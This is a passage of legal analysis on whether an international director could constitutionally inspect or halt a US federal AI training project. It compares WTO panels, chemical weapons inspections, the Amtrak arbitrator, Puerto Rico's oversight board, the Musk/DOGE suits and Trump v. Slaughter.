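None of these three rulings discussed the Appointments Clause, but they help explain why an objection based on it is weak against WTO panels. Under the Justice Department's 2007 test, someone is an officer only if their post carries power to bind the government or other people. A WTO panel can put the United States in breach of an international obligation, but it cannot change an import duty or order Commerce to act. The Trade Representative, whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed, decides whether the ruling affects American imports. On this view, even the Appellate Body's permanent members do not need an appointment under the Clause, because their posts carry no authority under US law.

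A critic could reply that WTO rulings constrain the United States more in practice than this legal arrangement suggests. The Clinton administration told Congress in 1994 that the United States would normally settle disputes in line with a panel's recommendations, and trading partners can impose real costs if it does not. The United States evidently does not think it can comfortably ignore every ruling, since it has kept the Appellate Body empty for years. The USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) defended limits on WTO rulings as vital to US sovereignty, arguing that they prevent the country from becoming subject to rules that Congress has not approved.

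The record gives the critic only limited support. In April 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on rulings from the early 2000s about Japanese steel and music copyright. It said it would confer with Congress about a remaining change to the law in the steel case. It had also not fully complied in cases brought by Korea and China. In the olives and zeroing disputes, American officials also chose how much to change and left other governments dissatisfied.

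Political pressure is different from a legal duty, as the Justice Department recognized in 2007 when discussing presidential advisers. A Trade Representative who complies because retaliation would hurt American farmers is still making a policy choice, unlike the Patent Office director in *Arthrex*. If a statute required compliance with every WTO ruling, the Trade Representative would no longer have that choice.

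Not everyone in the chain needs this freedom. Commerce has to write a conforming decision once the Trade Representative asks for one, but that order comes from an American official. Similarly, an AI project's engineers could have a duty to stop training whenever a designated US official accepted the Norwegian director's recommendation, as long as that official was free to reject it.

What happens if the official does nothing may matter just as much. Under section 129, the existing duty stays in place until the Trade Representative acts. For a dangerous training run, other governments might want the opposite rule, with the director's recommendation taking effect after an hour unless an American official blocked it. That rule would be closer to *Braidwood* than to section 129. In *Braidwood*, the Task Force's members were officers even though the Secretary had a year or more to block their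 recommendations. An hour of silence would be much weaker evidence than a year of it that an American had made the decision.

Keeping a properly appointed official on call and requiring her approval before anyone stopped the run would be safer. She would need access to the safety data and enough technical help to judge the director's reasons. *Freytag* suggests that her decision could be quick without being a formality. But her approval would add little if she had no way to check a recommendation or had standing instructions to accept every one.

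Other governments would have to accept that she might refuse. An AI agreement could copy the WTO and let them respond by withdrawing money, chips or data from the project, which would give the United States a reason to comply without making the director's decision binding. This remedy works fairly well for olives, because the EU can recover roughly what it lost by raising tariffs on American goods. It would be much less useful to a government that feared the training run itself, since the harm might occur before any retaliation took effect.

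## Chemical weapons inspectors at American sites

Unlike WTO adjudicators, chemical weapons inspectors have to visit American factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, lets employees of an international organization enter private plants, question their staff and read their records. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), the law professor John Yoo argued that this probably breached the Appointments Clause. Later that year, Congress passed a law that met much of his objection by requiring inspectors to have the owner's consent or a warrant from an American judge.

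### What the inspectors can do

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The ban is hard to police because many ordinary chemicals also have military uses. According to Yoo, a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could make 100 tons of chemical weapons in a year. Governments must therefore report on the plants that could make such weapons. The Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check. In 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that about 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection.

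The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors a right to "unimpeded access" to the site and lets them choose what to examine. They can see any records they think relevant. They can interview employees, although a government representative must be present and may object to irrelevant questions. If they want a photograph or a chemical sample, the plant's staff or government representatives normally take it for them.

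Under the annex, inspectors "shall not operate any facility" and must avoid delaying the plant's work unnecessarily. If the team in Ohio wanted to see a reactor running, it would have to ask the plant's representative, who must comply "to the extent possible."

After the visit, the team has ten days to write a factual report. If the facts suggest that the country has broken the Convention, the OPCW's Director-General informs the Executive Council, which is made up of member governments.

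### Who picks the sites

The Technical Secretariat chooses the sites for routine inspections. It regularly inspects plants that make the most dangerous substances, those on the Convention's Schedule 1, but the United States has only a few dozen such plants. Most of the 10,000 sites make organic chemicals that are not on any of the Convention's schedules. The Secretariat selects among these sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site.

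In a challenge inspection, another member government can choose any location in the United States, even one unconnected to the chemical industry. It must give reasons, and the Executive Council can block the request by a three-quarters vote if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The United States may protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but not to hide a violation.

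A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours. At an undeclared site, it must begin within 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, according to the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. The government that asked for the inspection may send an observer if the inspected country agrees. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors and is not bound by the Convention's confidentiality rules.

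### Yoo's argument

Many critics of the Convention worried about the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, for example, testified about it to a Senate subcommittee before ratification. Yoo was more concerned with who would conduct the searches.

A federal agent can enter a factory against the owner's wishes only because federal law allows it. Yoo argued that the inspectors' right to enter would also come from federal law, namely the Convention and a bill then before Congress that made it illegal to refuse or delay them. The bill also set criminal and civil penalties for violations they discovered. Yoo concluded that the inspectors would be doing much the same work as federal investigators.

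He then compared how American police and the Secretariat choose their targets. Police generally need to show a judge probable cause, and a court can throw out evidence from an unconstitutional search. The Secretariat would not have to explain its choice, and no American official could overrule it.

Finally, Yoo argued that the President could not dismiss the inspectors or give them orders, so voters who disliked their conduct would have nobody to hold responsible. If an inspector stole a company's trade secrets, the company would also have trouble getting compensation, because the inspector would have immunity and the federal law on suits against the government covered only the government's own employees. Yoo thought that people with this much power and independence had significant authority, and so had to be appointed under the Clause.

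The argument about the source of the inspectors' power is the most convincing, because a treaty organization has no power of its own to make an Ohio company admit them. But Yoo gave too little weight to the United States' control over individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. However, it cannot remove anyone from the team for an inspection the OPCW has already announced. So although the President cannot fire an inspector, he can usually keep one out of American plants.

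*Buckley* also creates a difficulty for Yoo, because the Supreme Court let the improperly appointed election commissioners go on investigating and gathering information, which is most of what inspectors do. Yoo read that permission as covering only work that Congress could do itself or that was far removed from law enforcement. His answer is reasonable for compulsory searches that could lead to criminal penalties, since these are fairly close to law enforcement. It would be less convincing if inspectors entered with permission and reported only to other governments.

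### The Justice Department's reply

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee considered these questions on September 10, 1996, at a hearing titled *Constitutional implications of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). The Office of Legal Counsel told the senators, as it had concluded a year earlier, that the Appointments Clause applies only to people who hold positions in the federal government. Inspectors work for the OPCW, so on this view the Clause did not apply to them, however much power they had.

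In a memorandum that May, the Justice Department had cited a 1986 appeals court decision about a regional electricity council in the Pacific Northwest. The court reasoned that the council's members did not serve under federal law, so it was "immaterial" whether they had significant authority over federal activity.

Yoo replied that this rule would make the Clause easy to avoid. Congress could have escaped its defeat in *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to members of Common Cause, a private campaign group. In another case, the Court had refused to let the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove, decide on automatic spending cuts, but under the department's rule Congress could have asked the Brookings Institution to make those decisions. Yoo thought state officials, such as those who enforce federal law, were different because they answer to voters and use the powers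 of their state offices.

The department could respond that the non-delegation doctrine would stop such schemes. In 1935 and 1936, the Supreme Court used it to strike down laws that gave legal force to codes written by industry groups. But as Yoo pointed out, the Court had not struck down a delegation by Congress since the New Deal, so the doctrine might offer little protection.

Yoo had the stronger argument, and in 2007 the Justice Department dropped its rule that an officer must be a federal employee. But his examples do not show that inspectors are officers. Common Cause would have made rules and sued people, and Brookings would have decided which spending to cut, whereas an inspector decides what to look at and writes a report.

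Yoo was also wrong to say that the merchant in *Auffmordt* had only an advisory or ministerial role, because the valuation he helped make was binding. But the case helps the inspectors less than the department suggested in 1996, because they have continuing jobs. Under the 2007 test, the main question is whether inspectors can bind anyone.

### Two limits and several remedies

Yoo accepted that the Clause could not cover everyone who helps carry out federal policy. Private citizens sue to enforce federal laws, and airlines search luggage and pass evidence to prosecutors, but nobody thinks they need to be appointed under it. He suggested two explanations for this.

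One approach was to apply the Clause only to people whom federal law gives discretion over the legal rights and duties of private parties. Advisory committees do not have that discretion, and an airline relies on its ordinary rights as a carrier. The inspectors would have that discretion because the bill forced owners to let them in.

The other was to apply the Clause only to core functions of government, such as law enforcement, military action and treaty negotiations. Running a railroad would not count, because the government would be acting more like a business. Yoo admitted that courts had found this distinction hard to draw, but he was fairly sure that searching private property for evidence of crimes was a core function.

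Either limit could help the Norwegian director. If the government owned the data center and employed everyone in it, her order to stop a training run might not affect any private person's rights. Training a general-purpose model also looks more like running a railroad than making arrests. The 2007 test is stricter because it also covers power to bind the government itself. Yoo offered his limits tentatively, and his broader concern about accountability counts against giving a foreign director control over federal staff. The limits would also help her much less if the project were military, or if she could impose rules on the model's private users.

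Yoo then considered how Congress could make the inspections lawful. Congress could reduce landowners' right to keep inspectors out, but might have to compensate them. It could let the Secretariat sue for access, but a lawsuit would take time and alert the owner. He preferred to have the Secretariat sign a voluntary agreement with each plant, so that the right to enter would come from a contract rather than federal power.

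Voluntary agreements would not help with a challenge inspection if the owner refused to cooperate. Yoo instead proposed letting the inspectors search under federal law but barring prosecutors from using the inspectors' findings against the owner. Other governments could still use the findings to show that the United States had broken the Convention.

### What Congress enacted in 1998

When Yoo wrote his article, Congress was considering two versions of the implementing law. He focused on a House bill that did not provide for warrants in routine inspections. He noted in a footnote that the Senate had passed a bill requiring the government to seek the owner's consent and to get a warrant if the owner refused. The law that Congress passed in October 1998 included both requirements.

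Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires every inspection to be authorized by the US National Authority, the government's contact point for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Federal employees accompany the inspectors. The President may also object to an individual inspector, and no court can review that decision.

The government must ask the owner for consent, and under the U.S. Code the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason." If the company in Ohio refused a routine inspection, the government would have to ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The government's affidavit would have to show, among other things, that the plant was subject to inspection and that the Secretariat had followed the Convention's procedures in choosing it. It would also have to show that the visit stayed within annual limits, including a national limit of 20 routine inspections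 for the less dangerous kinds of plant.

A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause. Another country's suspicion alone would not be enough. The President can also refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security.

These rules partly resemble Yoo's remedies. Like him, Congress relied first on the owner's consent. It also provided for agreements on how to inspect particular plants, but these are between the United States and the OPCW and cannot take away the owner's right to refuse. The inspection rules do not adopt his proposal to keep the findings out of prosecutions, and they require an FBI agent to accompany the team except at sites where the United States destroys its own chemical weapons. But they exclude employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, which makes the visit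 less likely to become a general regulatory inspection.

The law nevertheless resolves most of Yoo's objection. If an owner refuses entry, an American judge decides whether to authorize it, and the Secretary of Commerce can obtain and carry out some of the warrants. American officials, not the inspectors, therefore have the power to force entry. Under the 2007 test, this is good evidence that the inspectors do not hold federal offices.

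Some of the objection remains. In a routine case, the judge must issue the warrant if the affidavit meets the statutory conditions, even if she thinks the Secretariat has made a poor choice. Once the inspection is authorized, the inspectors decide what to examine within the limits of the warrant, and anyone who willfully obstructs the inspection breaks the law. The statute also does not make clear whether the National Authority can withhold authorization simply because it disagrees with the Secretariat.

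The President's right to refuse gives him firmer control, but a refusal that is legal under American law could still violate the Convention, which promises the other countries access to American sites. The 1998 Act also forbids sending any sample abroad for analysis, although the Convention lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories when they think it necessary.

### Inspections since 1998

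No court appears to have decided whether the inspectors need appointments under the Clause. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a part of the 1998 Act that does not concern inspections. *Brief for the United States* describes that part as a ban on individuals developing, acquiring or transferring chemical weapons. According to the National Constitution Center, the Court read the Act narrowly to avoid upsetting the balance between federal and state power.

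The consent rule probably makes a lawsuit less likely, because an owner who lets the inspectors in has little reason to sue. An owner who refuses would have a stronger case, but the government normally applies for the warrant without the owner present, so she would have to bring her challenge after the judge had issued the warrant.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts and escorts the inspection teams at the industrial sites it regulates. Its rules for challenge inspections require the team to work in the least intrusive way that will achieve its purpose, and allow the visit to exceed 84 hours only if the American team leader agrees. No country had undergone a challenge inspection when BIS published its undated guide for companies.

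The experience since 1998 therefore supports routine inspections more than challenge inspections. The United States has stayed in the Convention for almost three decades, and its ambassador to the OPCW, Nicole Shampaine (2026), told the Executive Council in March that the country "remains firmly committed" to it. This shows that the government can accept international inspectors when American officials control their access. It is much weaker evidence about searches that a foreign government demands and the owner resists, which is where Yoo's objection is strongest.

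### Inspecting a data center and running it

A federal AI project should be easier to inspect than the plant in Ohio. The government controls the building, so it can admit inspectors without compelling a private owner. The 1998 Act already provides for inspections of government facilities, with federal employees leading any contractors who come along. If a private company owned the data center, the agreement could use the Act's system of consent and warrants.

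Inspectors working for the Norwegian director could read the training logs, interview the engineers, and request a safety test on the model. Under a rule like the Convention's, they could not enter commands themselves and would have to ask the American supervisor to run the test. The Act's restriction on samples suggests another safeguard: inspectors could have the model tested on the project's own computers but could not take away a copy of its weights.

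The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weak precedent for the director's power to order a stop to the training run, because such an order requires the engineers to change what they are building and inspections do not. Under an inspection system, she could report that the run had crossed an agreed safety limit, and the member governments could press the United States to stop it, but an American official would still decide whether to do so.

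A statute could remove that choice by requiring the staff to stop whenever an inspector reported a violation. The inspector would still only be reporting facts, but the report would have the effect of an order. *Braidwood* suggests this effect matters, because the Task Force's members were officers even though their grades were expert judgments about medical evidence. It would be safer to send the inspector's report to a US official with the power to decide whether the run should continue.

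Inspectors would also need to arrive sooner than the Convention requires. A company might struggle to remove every trace of a chemical weapons plant in 108 hours, but an engineer could copy a model's weights or finish a dangerous training run in that time. The agreement could instead provide for equipment that continuously sent the director information about how the computers were being used. She would still only be observing the project, unless the equipment also let her shut down the computers remotely. She could then stop a training run without giving anyone an order, and the case for treating her as an officer would be about as strong as if she had given one.

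## Amtrak's arbitrator, Puerto Rico's oversight board and Elon Musk

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether foreign officials need appointments under the Clause, but they have been more willing to rule on domestic outsiders. In 2016 an appeals court struck down a law that would have let an arbitrator set standards for railroads. In 2020 the Supreme Court let a board run Puerto Rico's finances even though the Senate had never confirmed its members. The latest dispute concerns Elon Musk, who allegedly gave orders to federal agencies in 2025 without holding an office. The Norwegian director could cite the Puerto Rico ruling in her defense, though it fits her case poorly. The railroad and Musk rulings mostly count against her.

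### An arbitrator who could write the rules

Amtrak runs most of its trains on tracks that freight companies own. Federal law requires those companies to give passenger trains priority, but Amtrak has long complained of delays. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the Department of Transportation, to jointly write standards for punctuality and service. If they did not finish within 180 days, anyone involved could ask the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding.

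The freight companies had to write the standards into their contracts with Amtrak where practicable. If a train missed the standards for two quarters in a row, the Board could investigate and then order a freight company to pay damages for failing to give the train priority. If Amtrak had wanted trains to be on time 90 percent of the time and the FRA had wanted 80 percent, an arbitrator could have chosen 85 percent, and no federal official could have changed it.

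Amtrak and the FRA agreed on standards in 2010 without an arbitrator, but a trade group, the Association of American Railroads, challenged the law. It argued that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose and sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed but wrote separately, partly about the arbitrator. If a private person could do the job, he thought the law was plainly unconstitutional, since even the government accepted that Congress could not give regulatory power to private parties. If the arbitrator had to be a public official, he still saw a problem, because the law did not require a presidential appointee to approve the result. He thought inferior officers could do many things, but could not issue a final rule without that approval.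 He also pointed out that federal officers must swear an oath to support the Constitution and receive a commission from the President. The Norwegian director would not have sworn that oath or received a commission.

The appeals court struck down the scheme in April 2016. Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that it denied the freight companies due process because it let Amtrak regulate businesses it competed with for use of the tracks. She also held that it violated the Appointments Clause. Under *Edmond*, an inferior officer needs a superior, and the arbitrator would have had none, so the arbitrator was a principal officer, whom the Board had no power to appoint.

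This is hard to reconcile with the older arbitration cases. Like the merchant in *Auffmordt*, the arbitrator would have dealt with one matter and then left. Under the Justice Department's 2007 test, such a temporary job is not an office, however important the decision. *Edmond* explains which officers are principal, but not why someone with a single temporary assignment is an officer at all.

The most likely way to reconcile the cases is by what each person decided. The merchant valued one shipment under an existing law, while the arbitrator would have written a standard for railroads across the country that remained in force after the arbitrator left. This distinction is sensible, but the Office of Legal Counsel rejected a similar one in 1995, when it refused to limit *Auffmordt* to expert judgments that involved no policy.

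An AI agreement would be safer if it respected the distinction. Temporary arbitrators could decide whether a planned training run exceeded a limit that Congress or an American agency had set. If the agreement let them set the limit themselves, they would be doing the railroad arbitrator's job, and a trial court in Washington would have to take Brown's ruling seriously.

In 2018 the same appeals court removed the arbitration clause but kept the rest of the railroad law, including the joint process, because Amtrak could no longer impose a standard without the FRA's agreement. An international safety body could likewise help write standards for a federal AI project if an American agency had to agree to them. But if the two deadlocked, the project would have no standard, a problem the arbitrator was meant to prevent in the railroad law.

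### Puerto Rico and primarily local duties

By 2016 Puerto Rico owed its bondholders about $70 billion and could not pay. Congress created a Financial Oversight and Management Board with seven voting members and gave the elected governor a seat without a vote. The President chose the voting members, six of them from congressional leaders' lists, and those six did not need Senate confirmation. The Board could reject the island's budget and write its own. It could also take Puerto Rico into a form of bankruptcy, which it did in 2017.

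Aurelius, an investment firm that held Puerto Rican bonds, asked the courts to throw out the bankruptcy case because the Senate had not confirmed the Board's members. A federal appeals court agreed in 2019 that the members needed confirmation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2020, and no justice dissented from the result.

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the Clause applies everywhere, including Puerto Rico, but covers only officers whose duties are primarily federal. He relied on two other parts of the Constitution, which let Congress govern the District of Columbia and the territories. Under these powers Congress can do what a state legislature does, including creating local offices. Congress had created such offices since the founding, and many of the people who held them were elected or chosen in other ways the Clause does not provide for. Breyer saw no sign that anyone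 had thought this unconstitutional.

He then looked at the Board's work. Congress had placed it within the territorial government, and Puerto Rico paid its expenses. The Board enforced its subpoenas under Puerto Rican law. In the bankruptcy case it acted for Puerto Rico, not for the United States. Its decisions affected bondholders across the country, but that did not make its duties federal.

Breyer also explained why *Buckley* and *Freytag* did not decide the case. Those rulings help a court judge whether someone in the federal government has enough authority to be an officer, but not whether that authority is federal in the first place. Although an act of Congress gave the Board enormous power, its members were not officers of the United States.

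The Norwegian director could argue by analogy that her duties are primarily international. If her organization oversaw AI projects in 20 countries, the American data center might take up a small part of her time. The member states would pay her, and most of her decisions would concern other governments. She could cite the history of mixed commissions since the Jay Treaty, as Breyer cited the history of territorial governments. The word "primarily" would also help her, because it suggests that a court should consider the job as a whole. In *Freytag*, however, the Court held that an official's minor duties did not change the status his major duties gave him.

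But Breyer's argument depended on a separate government whose powers the Board could use. Puerto Rico has its own budget, laws and employees, and the Constitution expressly lets Congress provide for its government. No clause gives Congress a similar power to create international offices outside the federal government. The United States uses federal power when it makes an agreement with other countries.

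The director's order to stop the training run would also control federal employees and equipment. If Congress had let the Puerto Rico board give orders to the FBI's office in San Juan, the justices could hardly have called that part of its work local. A court might still accept that her inspections of foreign projects were international duties that needed no US appointment, but it would have little reason to say the same of her orders in Virginia.

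The concurring opinions suggest that some justices would be wary of extending the Puerto Rico ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas thought "primarily local" was too vague a test and preferred to ask whether officials used the powers of the national government, as the director probably would. Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted that officials chosen in Washington could count as local officers of an island to which Congress had granted self-government. Her doubt concerned Puerto Rico's right to govern itself, but it shows that some judges may not accept the label a statute gives an official.

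The analogy would be much stronger if member states jointly owned the data center and hired its staff. The director would then be running her own organization, but the US would no longer control the project.

### Musk and the dismantling of USAID

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump renamed a small White House technology office the US DOGE Service, after the "Department of Government Efficiency" he had promised. Musk became its public face as a "special government employee," a temporary status that limits service to 130 days a year. Trump's first order gave the office the fairly modest job of modernizing government technology. In later orders, he told agencies to consult DOGE staff about hiring, contracts and grants.

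On paper, then, DOGE mainly gave advice, but Musk described its work differently. In early February, he posted that he had spent the weekend feeding the US Agency for International Development (USAID) "into the wood chipper." Congress had established the agency by statute, and it had no Senate-confirmed head at the time.

Twenty-six current and former USAID workers sued Musk in Maryland on February 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. They argued that he was using an officer's power without an office or Senate confirmation. The government answered that he was only the President's adviser.

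Judge Theodore Chuang rejected that answer on March 18. He found that Musk's own statements showed "firm control over DOGE," Fortune (2025) reported. In a passage CBS News quoted, he wrote that the Clause would become "nothing more than a technical formality" if advisers could bypass properly appointed officials and run agencies themselves. He ordered the government to restore the workers' access to USAID's systems and to take no further steps to close the agency.

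The order was in force for a week. The federal appeals court for the region paused it on March 25, and three days later suspended it while the government appealed. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum thought the government would probably win, because the evidence so far suggested that Musk had advised the President and carried out his policies. His view was preliminary, but it remains the most important appellate opinion in Musk's favor. The appeal has been on hold since June 2025.

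In August, Chuang refused to dismiss most of the workers' case and let them sue on behalf of a larger class. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, DOGE Will Face Class Action Claims in USAID Suit*, the class members' shared questions included whether Musk had made the initial decision to dismantle USAID and whether a properly appointed officer should have made it.

That first question has been hard to answer. Chuang told the government to produce documents showing who had authorized the main steps, such as closing the headquarters and the website, and when, but it produced none. He inferred that officials had given the key orders orally and kept no record, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026). In February 2026 he therefore allowed the workers' lawyers to question Musk and two former USAID officials under oath about who had made the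 decisions, but not why.

### The case in Washington

Fourteen states filed a broader suit in Washington, D.C., the same day the USAID workers sued. Judge Tanya Chutkan refused to issue an immediate order blocking DOGE's work, because the states had not shown that it was about to harm them. But she thought their Appointments Clause argument was serious, and noted that even the government could identify no apparent legal authority for some of DOGE's actions.

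In March 2025 Chutkan ordered Musk and DOGE to answer written questions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk* reports that she rewrote one question to cover directives but not recommendations. An appeals court paused her order for more than three months, then rejected the government's challenge in July.

By then she had let the states' claim go ahead, holding in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that they had plausibly alleged that Musk was making an officer's decisions. WBHM's *Judge rules suit challenging DOGE and Elon Musk’s power over government* quotes her list of those decisions, which ended with "the very existence of federal agencies." She dismissed Trump from the case because courts do not normally issue such orders against a sitting President.

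The states later dropped their suit, but four nonprofit groups with a similar case wanted to continue. The Justice Department argued that Musk's departure from government had made the constitutional claims about him moot, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk’s US Government Role*.

Chutkan disagreed in March 2026. Her second opinion in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains why the head of DOGE could be an officer. The position was continuing because it would last at least 18 months and would pass to someone else when Musk's 130 days ran out. The authority was significant because, according to the nonprofits, he could end grants, dismiss workers and close agencies with almost no supervision, and officials did what he told them.

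The government's main defense was that only legal power can make someone an officer, and that Musk was not one because no law had created his office or given him the powers the nonprofits described. Chutkan called this argument "extraordinary." Under it, a President could escape the Clause by inventing an office, giving it unlawful powers and filling it without the Senate. She thought such conduct called for more scrutiny under the Clause.

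She also rejected a defense based on the appeals court's rule about policies devised by unappointed staff. That rule came from a case in which a staff member planned layoffs and an appointed official approved them. The nonprofits alleged instead that Musk made the plans and ordered appointed officials to carry them out.

Chutkan was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the nonprofits' allegations were true. She dismissed some of their other claims. In March 2026, USAID no longer existed, but both lawsuits were still open and neither judge had made a final ruling on whether Musk was an officer.

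### An adviser whom everyone obeys

An AI agreement could put the Norwegian director in a similar position. The agreement might give her only an advisory role, but the President could tell the data center's staff to do whatever she recommends. The American supervisor would then stop the training run as soon as the director called, even though the agreement wouldn't require it.

The Justice Department's 2007 opinion seems to allow this, since it accepted that an adviser can have great practical influence without any legal power. Chutkan accepted a version of that idea when she distinguished the head of DOGE from an influential adviser who counsels the President and passes on his decisions. By her reasoning, a problem arises when the director makes the decisions herself and American officials carry them out as orders.

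Chutkan's reasoning would also weaken the argument that the director is safe because Congress never created a post for her. If the President gave her control of the staff on his own authority, he would have done much the same as the nonprofits say he did for Musk. But Musk worked for the federal government, so neither judge had to decide whether someone outside it can be an officer. A court that preferred the Office of Legal Counsel's 1995 view could accept everything Chutkan wrote and still rule for the director.

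The USAID case suggests that records could decide a dispute about who was really in charge. If the supervisor noted the director's evidence, her own reasons and the time of her decision, the government could show that an American had decided to stop the run. But a log of 200 recommendations, each accepted within a minute, would look much more like obedience than judgment.

Chutkan let the nonprofits try to prove that Trump had merely rubber-stamped Musk's decisions. In *Freytag*, the Supreme Court declined to assume the same of the chief judge. The chief judge's legal duty to review the work may partly explain the difference. Giving the supervisor a similar duty in the AI agreement or the statute behind it would be an easy precaution.

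The two cases also differ on who could sue. Chutkan held that she could not hear the nonprofits' challenge to the firing of federal workers, because Congress had sent such disputes to special employment boards. Chuang let the USAID workers' suit proceed despite a similar objection. An engineer suspended for ignoring the director might therefore have to take the case to one of those boards first, and could wait a long time for a court to consider the Clause.

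Winning might not help much either. Chutkan wrote that a court could set aside policies that Musk had started if they were still causing harm. A court could also let the government restart a training run that the director had stopped. But if the director had ordered the release of the model's weights, setting aside that order would be useless once the weights were out.

### A director whom the President cannot dismiss

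Suppose the President nominated the Norwegian and the Senate confirmed her. Her appointment would then satisfy the Clause. But the other governments would want assurance that the President could not dismiss her for an unwelcome decision, and they might insist that she could be removed only for misconduct, and only if a majority of the member states agreed. That restriction would probably violate another part of Article II.

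Article II gives the executive power to the President and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the President must therefore be able to remove the people who use that power for him. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and he did not accuse her of any of these.

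Slaughter lost by six votes to three. Roberts relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 treated removal as a power the President already had. He reasoned that voters could not hold one President responsible for the executive branch if his "so-called assistants could exercise his power against his wishes." The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal at will. The dissenters did not think the founders had adopted a general rule of removal at will, and pointed to the dozens of agencies whose leaders are protected from it.

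Before this ruling, someone drafting an AI agreement could have cited the FTC as a model, since its expert members served fixed terms and the President could not dismiss them over policy. That model is no longer available for anyone who uses executive power. If the director could order federal employees to end a federal program, she would very likely be using executive power.

Her defenders could look for an exception, since Roberts left open whether the rule covers some functions traditionally outside the executive branch. He gave the Federal Reserve as a possible example because it resembles the early national banks. In a separate, narrow decision the same day, the Court held that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Jay Treaty commissions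 are as old as those early banks, so an arbitrator who settled disputes between governments might reasonably claim similar treatment. But the commissioners never managed a federal workforce, so their history would do little to help a director who did.

Modern practice would help even less. Roberts gave great weight to what the first Congresses and Presidents had done, but he did not accept that decades of agencies with leaders protected from removal justified the FTC's protection. By the same reasoning, the trade panels' long existence would be weak evidence that the President can share control of a federal project.

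The director could also argue that the removal rule does not apply to her because she works for the member states and is not the President's subordinate. But the Court in *Slaughter* objected to people using the President's power without answering to him, and a director outside his control would be a clearer case of that than an FTC commissioner.

*Slaughter* contains a hint about how to avoid the conflict. In 1792 Congress put the Chief Justice on a board that inspected the nation's coins. The President could not remove him from the Supreme Court, but Roberts thought the President could have removed him from the board. An AI agreement could treat the director the same way. The President could end her authority over the American project at any time and for any reason, but she would keep her international post.

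That power would have to take effect promptly. If it took 30 days, federal employees would remain under her orders for a month after the President had decided they should not be. A government's objection to a chemical weapons inspector it has already accepted has that 30-day delay.

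## What scholars say about giving federal power to international bodies

Most of the scholarship on this problem predates *Arthrex*, *Slaughter* and the ruling on Puerto Rico's oversight board. Law professors argued about it mainly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, as trade and arms control bodies gained new powers. They called it international delegation, which Bradley and Kelley (2008) define as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body to make decisions or take actions. Few focused on appointments, but they disagreed about whether someone who does not answer to American voters may exercise federal power, and the Norwegian director's case depends partly on the answer.

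### The critics and their remedies

In 2000, soon after protesters disrupted a WTO meeting in Seattle, the law professor Julian Ku thought their anger had more constitutional substance than most academics would admit, because the federal government was giving some international organizations real powers. Congress can abolish an agency by statute, but not a body that belongs to many countries. Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes Ku's description of such bodies as "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control."

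Curtis Bradley connected this worry to the Appointments Clause in 2003. According to Zaring, he thought that giving power to an international body might breach the Clause's terms and defeat its purposes. Those purposes are to stop any branch of government from gaining power at another's expense and to make appointments publicly accountable. Bradley thought accountability could matter even when the President had lost no power. Even if the President were happy for the director to run the data center, the foreign governments that elected her would not answer to American voters.

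Ku and John Yoo, the critic of the chemical weapons inspections, developed the argument in their 2012 book *Taming Globalization*. *Debating Sovereignty*, a Law & Liberty essay that sets out the book's ideas, compares international bodies with the independent commissions of the New Deal. International officials must be free from any one nation's control to stay neutral, and Congress likewise protected the commissioners from dismissal by the President. The comparison is worse for the director now than in 2012, because *Slaughter* has since removed that protection from officials who use executive power.

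The essay proposes three remedies. Courts should presume that treaties are not self-executing, so that Congress has to act before they become enforceable domestic law. The President should have the main authority to interpret and end international obligations. States should take the lead in carrying out agreements on subjects they have traditionally controlled, such as family and property law. The essay recommends these as prudent policies, without trying to show that the Constitution requires them.

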